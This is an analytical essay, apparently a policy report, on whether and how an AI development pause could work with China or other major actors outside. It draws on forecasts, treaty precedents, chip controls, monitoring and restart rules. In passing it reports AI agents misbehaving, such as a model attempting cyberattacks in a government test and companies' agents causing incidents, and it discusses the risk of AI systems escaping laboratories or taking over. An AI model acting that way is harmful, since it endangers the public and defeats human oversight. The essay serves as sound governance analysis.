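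The distance is very uncertain. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence without a slowdown. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Others expect much slower progress. Within the AI Futures Project alone, median forecasts for the full automation of coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. This disagreement wouldn't affect the time gained if the catch-up rate were 1, because the time gained would always equal the lead, but at a rate of 0.6 each extra month of distance adds about 20 days to the time gained.

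### What slower development would delay

No company has proposed to stop entirely, so the more practical estimates concern partial restrictions. The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI comes to automate AI research, and several groups of forecasters have used it or its assumptions to test proposals.

| Restriction | Milestone | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
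| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

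The first five rows come from Lifland, who warned that the uncertainty is high and that the first figure is probably a little too low. The waiting periods gain more time because they apply again to each new model. But Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The figures for the 14-day wait also assume that companies keep observing it throughout the period of rapid progress.

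Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the same model with superintelligence as the milestone. In their runs, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They explained that researchers lose little because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their results agree with Lifland's, but an error in the shared model could affect both.

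*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) is the source of the estimate for the compute cap. Companies would use the freed chips to serve customers and do safety research. A year is longer than most estimates of the American lead but about as long as China would need to catch up, so this is roughly the most that American companies could do alone without being overtaken. The waiting periods are well below that limit.

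### Whether a partial pause favours the reckless

The usual argument against pausing alone is older than the 2026 slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate held in 2023, records the worry that the companies most concerned about safety are the likeliest to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one hurts them for no gain. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The developers who would stop are more careful than those who would continue.
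2. The outsiders will catch up before the members have learned to make advanced AI safe.
3. Whoever leads when AI becomes dangerous will determine how carefully it is built, or will gain power over everyone else.
4. Nothing the members do with the extra time makes up for losing the lead.

Nora Belrose, who took part in the debate, predicted that a pause would make AI development in non-participating countries faster and less safe. She expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to those countries or work remotely for their laboratories, and the governments there to try to attract investment. A narrower lead also leaves the participating countries less time to pause later, when a pause might matter more.

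The evidence on who is careful is mixed. The companies that would pause may be more careful than their rivals but still not careful enough. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". In the joint government test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Yet the worst known incidents of 2026 involved American agents, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its own agents, according to Parrack.

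Racing does not reliably protect a lead. If American companies can't keep a foreign state from stealing their model weights, going faster mainly gives that state a better model. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when AI becomes superhuman. This depends on the companies securing their models during the pause, and Parrack thinks they would probably need government help.

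Bauschard argues that a country can have the best model and still lag in drones, factories or energy, and that a few months' lead on benchmarks may not bring military dominance. A very large American lead could even be dangerous if China's leaders thought their chance to act was running out and moved first against Taiwan or American AI projects. Parrack adds that with nine times the compute, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers even if both countries' models were equally good. These points weaken the third premise for ordinary AI, but they are less convincing for a system so capable that having it first would be decisive.

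Supporters of a partial pause also count the risk from the members' own systems, because the total risk depends on how many developers are racing as well as on who leads. Suppose four members and one outsider are each about to build a system with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. If the four members stop, it falls to 5%, and the outsider's risk would have to more than quadruple to cancel the benefit. The example overstates the benefit in one respect, because real developers share methods and therefore mistakes, so their risks are not independent.

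It is harder to say how much safer the members could make AI in the time gained. The AI Futures Project used hypothetical numbers to illustrate one proposal. It supposed that a full-speed race carried a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation could keep the United States ahead of China while lowering this chance to about 40%, which would still be a terrible risk.

A pause might also lead the outsider to stop. China's government has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI, and it could slow down without a treaty if it felt less pressure to hurry. There is a partial precedent in November 1958, when the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons after the United States did. But the Soviet Union had proposed a halt to tests months earlier, and China has made no comparable offer on AI.

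Current estimates suggest that China would probably not catch up during a pause of a few months, so the argument about reckless outsiders does not defeat a pause that short. The argument is much stronger against a pause that lasts well over a year, or one that starts before the members have secured their models. The AI Futures Project suggests that members could restart early if China came close, but they would have to notice in time, and restarting can be slow. In 1961 the United States needed more than seven months to prepare for atmospheric nuclear tests.

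### The sudden-jump objection

Critics also worry that AI will improve in one leap when a pause ends, rather than gradually. In the 2023 version of this objection, chips keep improving while nobody trains larger models, and companies then use all the accumulated hardware at once. Gradual progress is safer because researchers can find faults in weaker systems before stronger ones exist.

During a pause, companies can accumulate better methods as well as chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If companies delayed large training runs for a year but kept up all their other research, the first run afterwards could get about 3.5 times as much out of the same chips. For this reason, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would let training continue and delay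 the use of each new model instead. The same problem applies to Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, though six weeks is too short for methods to improve much.

In the simple model, a jump worth five months of progress takes five months off the time gained, so a pause that would have gained 15 months gains ten. The jump cancels the whole gain only if hidden progress ran at full speed throughout, which would mean the members had not really paused. Losing gradual testing is the more serious problem, and it grows with the length of the pause. The AI Futures Project calls unused chips "dry tinder" and expects the problem to be worst if a long international agreement collapses. A short national pause would leave fewer unused chips.

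wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, who opposes a pause, predicts nearly the opposite. Investment in AI depends on momentum, so a pause would frighten investors and restarting would be difficult. If that is right, companies would buy fewer chips and there would be less of a jump. But the members would also lose their ability to speed up again if an outsider came close, which is the main safeguard in most proposals for pausing alone. The two objections can't both apply at full strength, and which one does probably depends on whether companies can keep selling their existing models during the pause. One AI Futures Project proposal would have them spend all their compute on serving customers, which would keep revenue coming in.

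### How the answer depends on the goal

If the goal is to prevent any dangerous system anywhere, a partial pause can only postpone failure. The outsider reaches the dangerous level after (*L* + *D*)/*r* months, and the members' restraint changes that only if it lowers *r*. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year acting alone, compared with years or even decades under an international agreement. For anyone who thinks, like Lifland, that safe superintelligence needs many years of work, a pause without China is therefore at best a first step.

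A pause meant to reduce the members' own accidents starts working immediately, however quickly outsiders catch up. Developers that stop training stop creating new agents that might escape, although their existing models still need watching. Such a pause could also delay members less than it seems. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced halts and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, so a steadier pace might be nearly as fast.

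Members who want time to negotiate have *L*/*r* months before the outsider catches up, which is between 4.5 and 15 months at the catch-up rates in the first table. The five naval powers agreed on their battleship treaty in three months, but the nuclear powers took almost five years from their first test-ban talks to the treaty of 1963. Larsen and Dean think the year gained by their compute cap is probably not enough by itself to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more lasting system.

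The members' bargaining position changes as their lead shrinks. While they are well ahead, they can offer to hold back something the outsider can't yet match, but an agreement to freeze would keep the outsider behind. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and gave notice twelve years later that it would withdraw. When the two sides are nearly level, a freeze looks fairer to the outsider, but the members' lead is then too small for them to wait if it refuses.

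## Design features for an AI pause with major actors outside

The time a pause gains depends mostly on how fast outsiders catch up. Members can withhold chips and knowledge to slow them, watch for large training runs, and agree in advance when to restart. Two groups have worked out detailed plans for an international pause or slowdown.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a level that 50 to 100 models had passed by mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. The halt could last for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The draft also has rules for dealing with other countries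 that don't join.

The AI Futures Project released a proposal called Plan A in July 2026. Under the plan, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would locate each other's AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities in step. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, say this would delay superintelligence to 2040. Lifland described a fallback, Plan B, in case negotiations fail. The United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, and would also try to slow China down.

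MIRI's draft and Plan A both require China's participation, and Plan B isn't really a pause. A pause without a major power would have to combine parts of all three, and for now it is more likely than a pause that includes every major power. Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts did not expect a slowdown deal, and the meeting produced none.

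### Starting without everyone

A pause could begin once countries holding a set share of the world's AI chips have joined. The Montreal Protocol used a rule of this kind, based on CFC consumption, and took effect on schedule. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect because it requires ratification by 44 named states, some of which have not ratified it.

A share rule would work less well for AI than it did for CFCs, because one country holds so many of the chips. Suppose the United States has 72% of them, China 8% and everyone else 20%. (These shares are hypothetical, but their ratio matches Parrack's estimate that the United States has nine times as much compute as China.) If the threshold is two-thirds, China can't block the pause by staying out, but the United States can, because all other countries together hold only 28%. A threshold of 25% would remove the American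 veto, but the pause could start with 72% of the world's chips outside it.

Counting chip holdings also leaves out countries that matter for other reasons. The Netherlands owns few AI chips but has the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Negotiators could add a second condition that the main chipmaking countries have joined, but that would give each of them a veto. Separate export agreements would be a better way to get their cooperation. For Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state, MIRI suggests copying an existing arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

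A share rule lets willing countries begin a pause and makes staying out less attractive to the rest, provided that members control something the rest need. Critics can object that a pause isn't worth starting without China. MIRI itself estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a joint American and Chinese pause might gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. These estimates are a good reason to keep recruiting countries after the threshold is met, but they don't justify giving any country a veto.

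### Chips, machines and rented computers

Members of an AI pause would control the chip supply, at least at first. The table gives MIRI's account of the supply chain in 2025.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States | Huawei |
| Making the processors | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | Taiwan | SMIC |
| Making extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, the only supplier | Netherlands | In development |
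| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | In development |

Under the draft agreement, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely, but buying machines would require the approval of both the United States and China. Machines would face the stricter rule because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a machine can make new chips for much longer. Without the approval requirement, a country could join, build up its chip industry and then leave.

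The draft would let outsiders rent computers in member countries over the internet, because inspectors would already be monitoring those computers, but members could ban such rentals. Renting is probably worth allowing for small countries, since it gives them less reason to build their own data centres. The case is weaker for a rival power, because even if it used rented chips only for permitted work, it could then use more of its own chips for training.

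The trade bans on CFCs and driftnet-caught fish support this approach, but they worked by closing markets to outsiders that had other sources of income. Denying chips is closer to an arms embargo, and the target can respond by making its own chips. MIRI thought in 2025 that China was making slow progress because modern chips are so complex. Anthropic has called American export controls "incredibly successful", though it competes with the Chinese developers the controls hold back. Reports in November 2026 that those developers might fall further behind suggest the controls were still working. That could change within a few years, and a ban gives China another reason to spend heavily on replacing foreign suppliers.

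Chips that an outsider already has are a more immediate problem. MIRI estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China. By its figures, 100,000 of them working together could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. A run of 10²⁷ operations, about the size used to train the largest current models, would take about four months. The smuggled chips are probably not all in one place, and they wear out. Still, an export ban that starts on the first day of a pause would take years to have its full effect.

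An export ban also strains diplomatic relations. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September plan, which paired a slowdown with tighter export controls, as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Members could reduce the strain by promising to lift the ban for any country that joins and accepts inspections, as the ozone treaty did for countries that met its limits. China would have more reason to believe this promise if the treaty text included it from the start.

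### Weights, methods and people

An outsider that lacks chips can still benefit from members' work by stealing model weights, copying published methods or hiring researchers. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty addressed a similar problem by barring members from selling or giving their warships to any other country's navy.

Members' first priority would be to secure their model weights, because theft can erase a lead in a day. They would also need to stop releasing the weights of their best models before the pause begins, since nobody can recall them afterwards. MIRI's draft acknowledges that the weights of many existing models are already public, and limits further training of those models to 10²³ operations. That limit would bind only members, so outsiders could keep improving the models.

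The draft would also forbid members and their citizens from helping with banned research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban would cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Researchers who moved abroad to continue could face arrest, and those who stayed could receive paid positions in safer work. In the 1990s the United States and others set a precedent for such payments by funding an international centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs.

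This is plausible because so few people are involved. MIRI's draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. But if so few people are critical, an outsider would gain a lot by hiring 20 of them. One startup reportedly considered moving its embryo-editing work abroad even though no change in the law had prompted it. A long AI pause would give researchers a stronger reason to move.

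Restrictions on publishing are harder to defend because they limit free speech and make it difficult for outside scientists to check whether AI is safe. Plan A would instead make frontier companies' methods public. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic warned that someone would then probably find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing.

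Which side is right depends largely on who is outside the pause. Openness helps the United States and China monitor each other if both are members. If China is outside, openness would give it the members' best methods and help it catch up faster. Members of a pause without China should therefore publish their safety research but share methods for making models more capable only among themselves. The line between the two will often be unclear, as funding agencies found when they had to define dangerous virus research.

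### What members could offer and refuse

The ozone treaty used money and trade pressure to bring in developing countries. MIRI proposes something similar for AI. Members would share computing power for uses such as medical research, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Under Plan A, other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI creates, which is a good offer for a country that could never build a frontier model.

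Members would also ban imports of AI services from outsiders. MIRI argues for this partly on domestic political grounds. If a foreign company can undercut members' companies by ignoring safety rules, the members' companies will press their governments to leave the agreement. Because a ban protects these companies, members' commitment to enforce it is more credible. Scott Barrett made the same point about trade bans and leakage in the ozone treaty.

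The comparison with CFCs gets weaker the longer a pause lasts, however. Substitutes for CFCs got cheaper, so refusing to trade in CFCs cost members less each year. During an AI pause, members' models would stay roughly the same while the outsider's improved. An import ban would cost members little in the first year but perhaps a great deal in the third, when their companies could see foreign rivals using much better models. Customs officers also can't stop a download, although governments can check what large companies and public bodies use. An import ban therefore suits a short pause, or a long one in which the outsiders are weak.

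*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) proposes that the United States offer China mutual limits and be ready to throttle trade if it refuses. Salib argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. But the threat to close American markets worked on driftnet fleets because much less trade was at stake, so the United States had little to lose. A trade war with China would hurt both sides badly, and a threat by Washington alone would be less believable than one by a group that buys most of China's exports.

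### What members can see from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts, plus power lines and cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. Smaller clusters are much harder to find. The table is adapted from MIRI's draft, which rates how useful each method would be for international checks.

| Method | Does it need the observed state's consent? | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
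|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Not for satellites | Very useful | Somewhat | No | No |
| Electricity use | Only for detailed records | Very useful | No | No | No |
| Chip sales records | Not if members make the chips | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | No | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Yes | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
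| *Days to reach 10²⁴ operations* | | *1.2* | *12* | *117* | *731* |

MIRI rated these methods for countries that had joined the agreement, and some would work less well on countries outside it. Sales records don't show where smuggled chips ended up, or how many chips China has made for itself. Whistleblowers would need a way out of the country, and although the draft agreement offers them and their families asylum, it would be unwise to count on many coming forward.

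Even a complete map of data centres would not show what the chips are doing. A company may be training a new model or running an existing one for customers, and the two look much the same in satellite images. Inspectors inside the building could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also fit slow network cables to hinder training, which needs far more communication between chips than serving customers does. All of these measures require consent. More automated checks would depend on security features that current chips lack. MIRI thought those might take two to five years to develop, while Plan A expects usable monitoring technology in one to two.

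Algorithmic progress may be the biggest gap in monitoring outsiders without their consent, since a researcher can improve an algorithm with a small cluster or none. According to MIRI, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. Satellites can find a cluster of 10,000 chips but not one of 120. This kind of monitoring is therefore much more useful early in a pause than later, unless outsiders also stop improving their algorithms, which members can't check.

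An AI pause could follow the example of the 1963 test ban and limit only what members can observe, which at present means large computing clusters. Monitoring stations abroad detected North Korea's nuclear tests and China's illegal CFC emissions, which gives some grounds for optimism about the first few years of a pause.

Plan A's figures are more encouraging, but they depend on China's cooperation. Plan A estimates that the US and Chinese governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes its authors as giving such a project less than a 10% chance of success. The commenter objected that China could gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States. This is a reasonable point about motives,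 but the deal would also restrict the use of most of China's chips.

Inspection rules matter even among members. Under the draft agreement, inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. MIRI responds that each would also gather its own intelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a 15-member council order inspections by majority vote. That rule would be better for catching cheating, but the great powers are less likely to accept it.

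### Matching, reviews and restarting

If an outsider goes ahead, members need a response between doing nothing and abandoning the pause. A matching clause for AI might work like the naval ones. If an outsider trained a model with ten times the permitted computing power, members could notify one another, consult for a fixed period and then raise their own limit by up to the same factor.

Matching an outsider's battleships made members safer because a bigger ship could fight another bigger ship. It is much less clear that a second dangerous AI system would protect anyone from the first. If the main fear is that developers will lose control of their systems, matching adds another chance of disaster. Matching makes more sense below the level at which members think a model could escape control, where the concern is falling behind in ordinary military or commercial uses. Above that level, members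 could respond to an outsider's progress by strengthening their cyber defences or tightening chip controls.

Members would also have to know what the outsider has done. Japan's silence about its battleships led the naval powers to assume the worst, but an AI outsider could more easily seem less advanced than it is. If it wants members to stay paused, it can release weak models and keep its best ones secret. A restart rule based only on published models would then take effect too late.

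One solution is for members to assume that the outsider is progressing unless it lets them check. At the start, they would estimate how quickly it will catch up. A nine-month lead that shrank by 0.6 months each month would be gone by month 15. If restarting takes four months, members would have to decide by month 11. They could extend the pause if the outsider accepted inspections and these showed it was behind schedule. The gun limit in the 1936 naval treaty had a similar automatic deadline. However, members might restart in response to progress that never happened. They can reduce this risk by restarting slowly, as Plan B proposes.

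Some triggers could instead stop development. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other. For example, both might agree to halt a type of training if an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory. An outsider might accept such a rule more easily than a general pause because it would not have to stop anything until the trigger occurred. It would still need a way to verify that the other side had stopped too.

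Review dates matter because temporary halts tend to become permanent or collapse. The whaling moratorium was due for review by 1990 and is still in force. MIRI's draft calls for a conference every three years, which seems too slow when the leading country is less than a year ahead. The draft partly compensates by letting the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency. If a major power stays outside the pause, a review every three or six months would be more suitable. At each review, the pause should either end unless members vote to continue it, or continue unless they vote to end it. Ending by default makes it easier for nervous governments to join. Continuing by default is probably better if members trust one another reasonably well, because one member can't as easily end the pause by stalling.

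### Leaving the pause

A member that leaves can take its chips and knowledge with it, so the draft would require it to give 12 months' notice and spend that time handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Older treaties required far less. Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the naval system, but could keep its shipyards and plan new battleships in the meantime.

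The obvious difficulty is that a government angry enough to leave won't destroy its most valuable technology on the way out. It might not join in the first place if it had to promise to. MIRI mentions some ways to make the duty enforce itself:

- Each side could install switches in the other's data centres that permanently shut them down.
- New chips could need regular approval from several members to keep working.
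- Members could put important data centres in third countries, where others could seize them.

Plan A uses the last of these. China's new data centres would go to Canada and America's to Mongolia, so each country's chips would be within easy reach of its rival. If the deal collapsed, each side would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other could take them. But a crisis would give both sides a reason to act first, and a false alarm could destroy computers that hospitals and businesses depend on.

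These measures are for rivals that have both joined. If China is outside, American allies would gain little from putting their data centres within its reach, and the United States would not want a switch that stops it from restarting. A simpler exit rule would suit such a pause better. Members would give a few months' notice, keep protecting shared secrets after leaving, and lose access to shared computing power. The notice period should be at least as long as the remaining members need to restart, and they should be free to start preparing as soon as they receive it.

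Under the 1922 naval treaty, any one power could end the treaty for everyone by giving notice. That rule would be a mistake in a large AI coalition, because one small country could end the pause by leaving. It would make more sense to end the pause only if the remaining members' share of chips fell below the level needed to start it.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Article XII of MIRI's draft would let any member act against a country that it credibly believes is trying to build superintelligence, including one that never joined. The first steps would normally be trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed or there was no time for them, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make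 it stop, and it could not occupy territory.

MIRI argues that these threats would make the pause more effective, and that writing them down is safer because outsiders would know what to expect and the rules could prevent governments from using AI as an excuse for other wars. The draft requires the coalition's council to review each action. But the council can act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack.

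The precedents are mostly attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. The draft agreement cites the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Sanctions did not stop North Korea, and its neighbours had good reason not to go beyond sanctions once it could retaliate.

A strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Only the members of a pause would have agreed not to treat such a strike as aggression, so a country outside it could still do so. It would also be hard to prove that the strike was justified. The United States and China still disagree about whether a tiny seismic event in 2020 was a nuclear test, and a suspicious training run would leave less public evidence. Even cyber sabotage, which seems milder, could lead to escalation, because the victim might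 not be able to tell it from preparation for a larger attack.

Some strategists think this kind of deterrence already exists, because each power could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes Plan A's arrangement for destroying chips as a version of it. Even if the strategists are right, an AI pause should not depend on this deterrence. Governments will keep the option to use sabotage or force whatever the agreement says, and a clause authorising attacks on non-members would make China less willing to talk. Members could reasonably write economic sanctions into the agreement and leave force to the existing law of self-defence, which is already contested.

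### Small states, China or the United States outside

A design feature can be decisive or useless depending on which actor is outside the pause. The ratings below are judgements based on the supply chain and chip holdings described above.

| Feature | Small states outside | China outside a US-led pause | United States outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start based on chip share | Works | Works | Fails at any useful threshold |
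| Denying chips and machines | Strong | Useful for some years | Possible on paper |
| Protecting weights and methods | Useful | Essential | Little effect |
| Shared compute and import bans | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Monitoring without consent | Good for large clusters | Good for large clusters | Good, but changes little |
| Matching and restart rules | Seldom needed | Essential | Little use |
| Force | Dangerous | Far too dangerous | Far too dangerous |

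**Small states outside.** If the United States, China and the chipmaking countries are all members, the rest of the world has few ways to build frontier AI. MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make the most advanced chips. Members could offer computing power to countries that join and refuse chips to those that don't. The main dangers are that a member uses an outsider to hide its own research, or that better methods eventually let a small cluster train frontier AI. Both take time, so this kind of pause might last for years. A small state with a grievance could still cause trouble by hosting researchers whom members have driven out. Members could pay those researchers themselves, which would cost less than bombing the host.

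If China stays outside the pause, members can't stop its AI development, but chip controls, secure model weights and limits on sharing methods would all slow its catching up. Restart rules would prevent it from overtaking members unnoticed. These measures could make a pause of several months to a year workable. China's own chips, its secret progress and the members' growing economic losses would all count against a longer pause.

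These measures also make it harder to bring China in. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. A deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. No inspection system can resolve this dispute, because it is about who ends up ahead. But the two governments could start before they settle it, with steps that MIRI recommends for an early stage, such as notifying each other of major training runs and exchanging confidential reports on their most dangerous systems. The 1936 naval treaty required similar notices about new ships.

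**The United States outside.** A pause that leaves out the country with the best models and most of the chips would barely delay dangerous AI, because American developers would build it at about the same time anyway. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply things that American companies can't easily replace, and if all three stopped supplying them, American developers would feel it within a few years as their chips aged. But those governments rely on the United States for trade or defence, and Astral Codex Ten describes the chipmaking countries other than the United States and China as client states "kept on very short leashes". They are unlikely to impose the kind of export restrictions on the United States that it has asked them to impose on China.

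A pause by China and others without the United States could still reduce the number of developers taking risks. It would also weaken Trump's argument that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. If China had verifiably stopped, American companies could slow down without losing that lead, although nothing would oblige them to.
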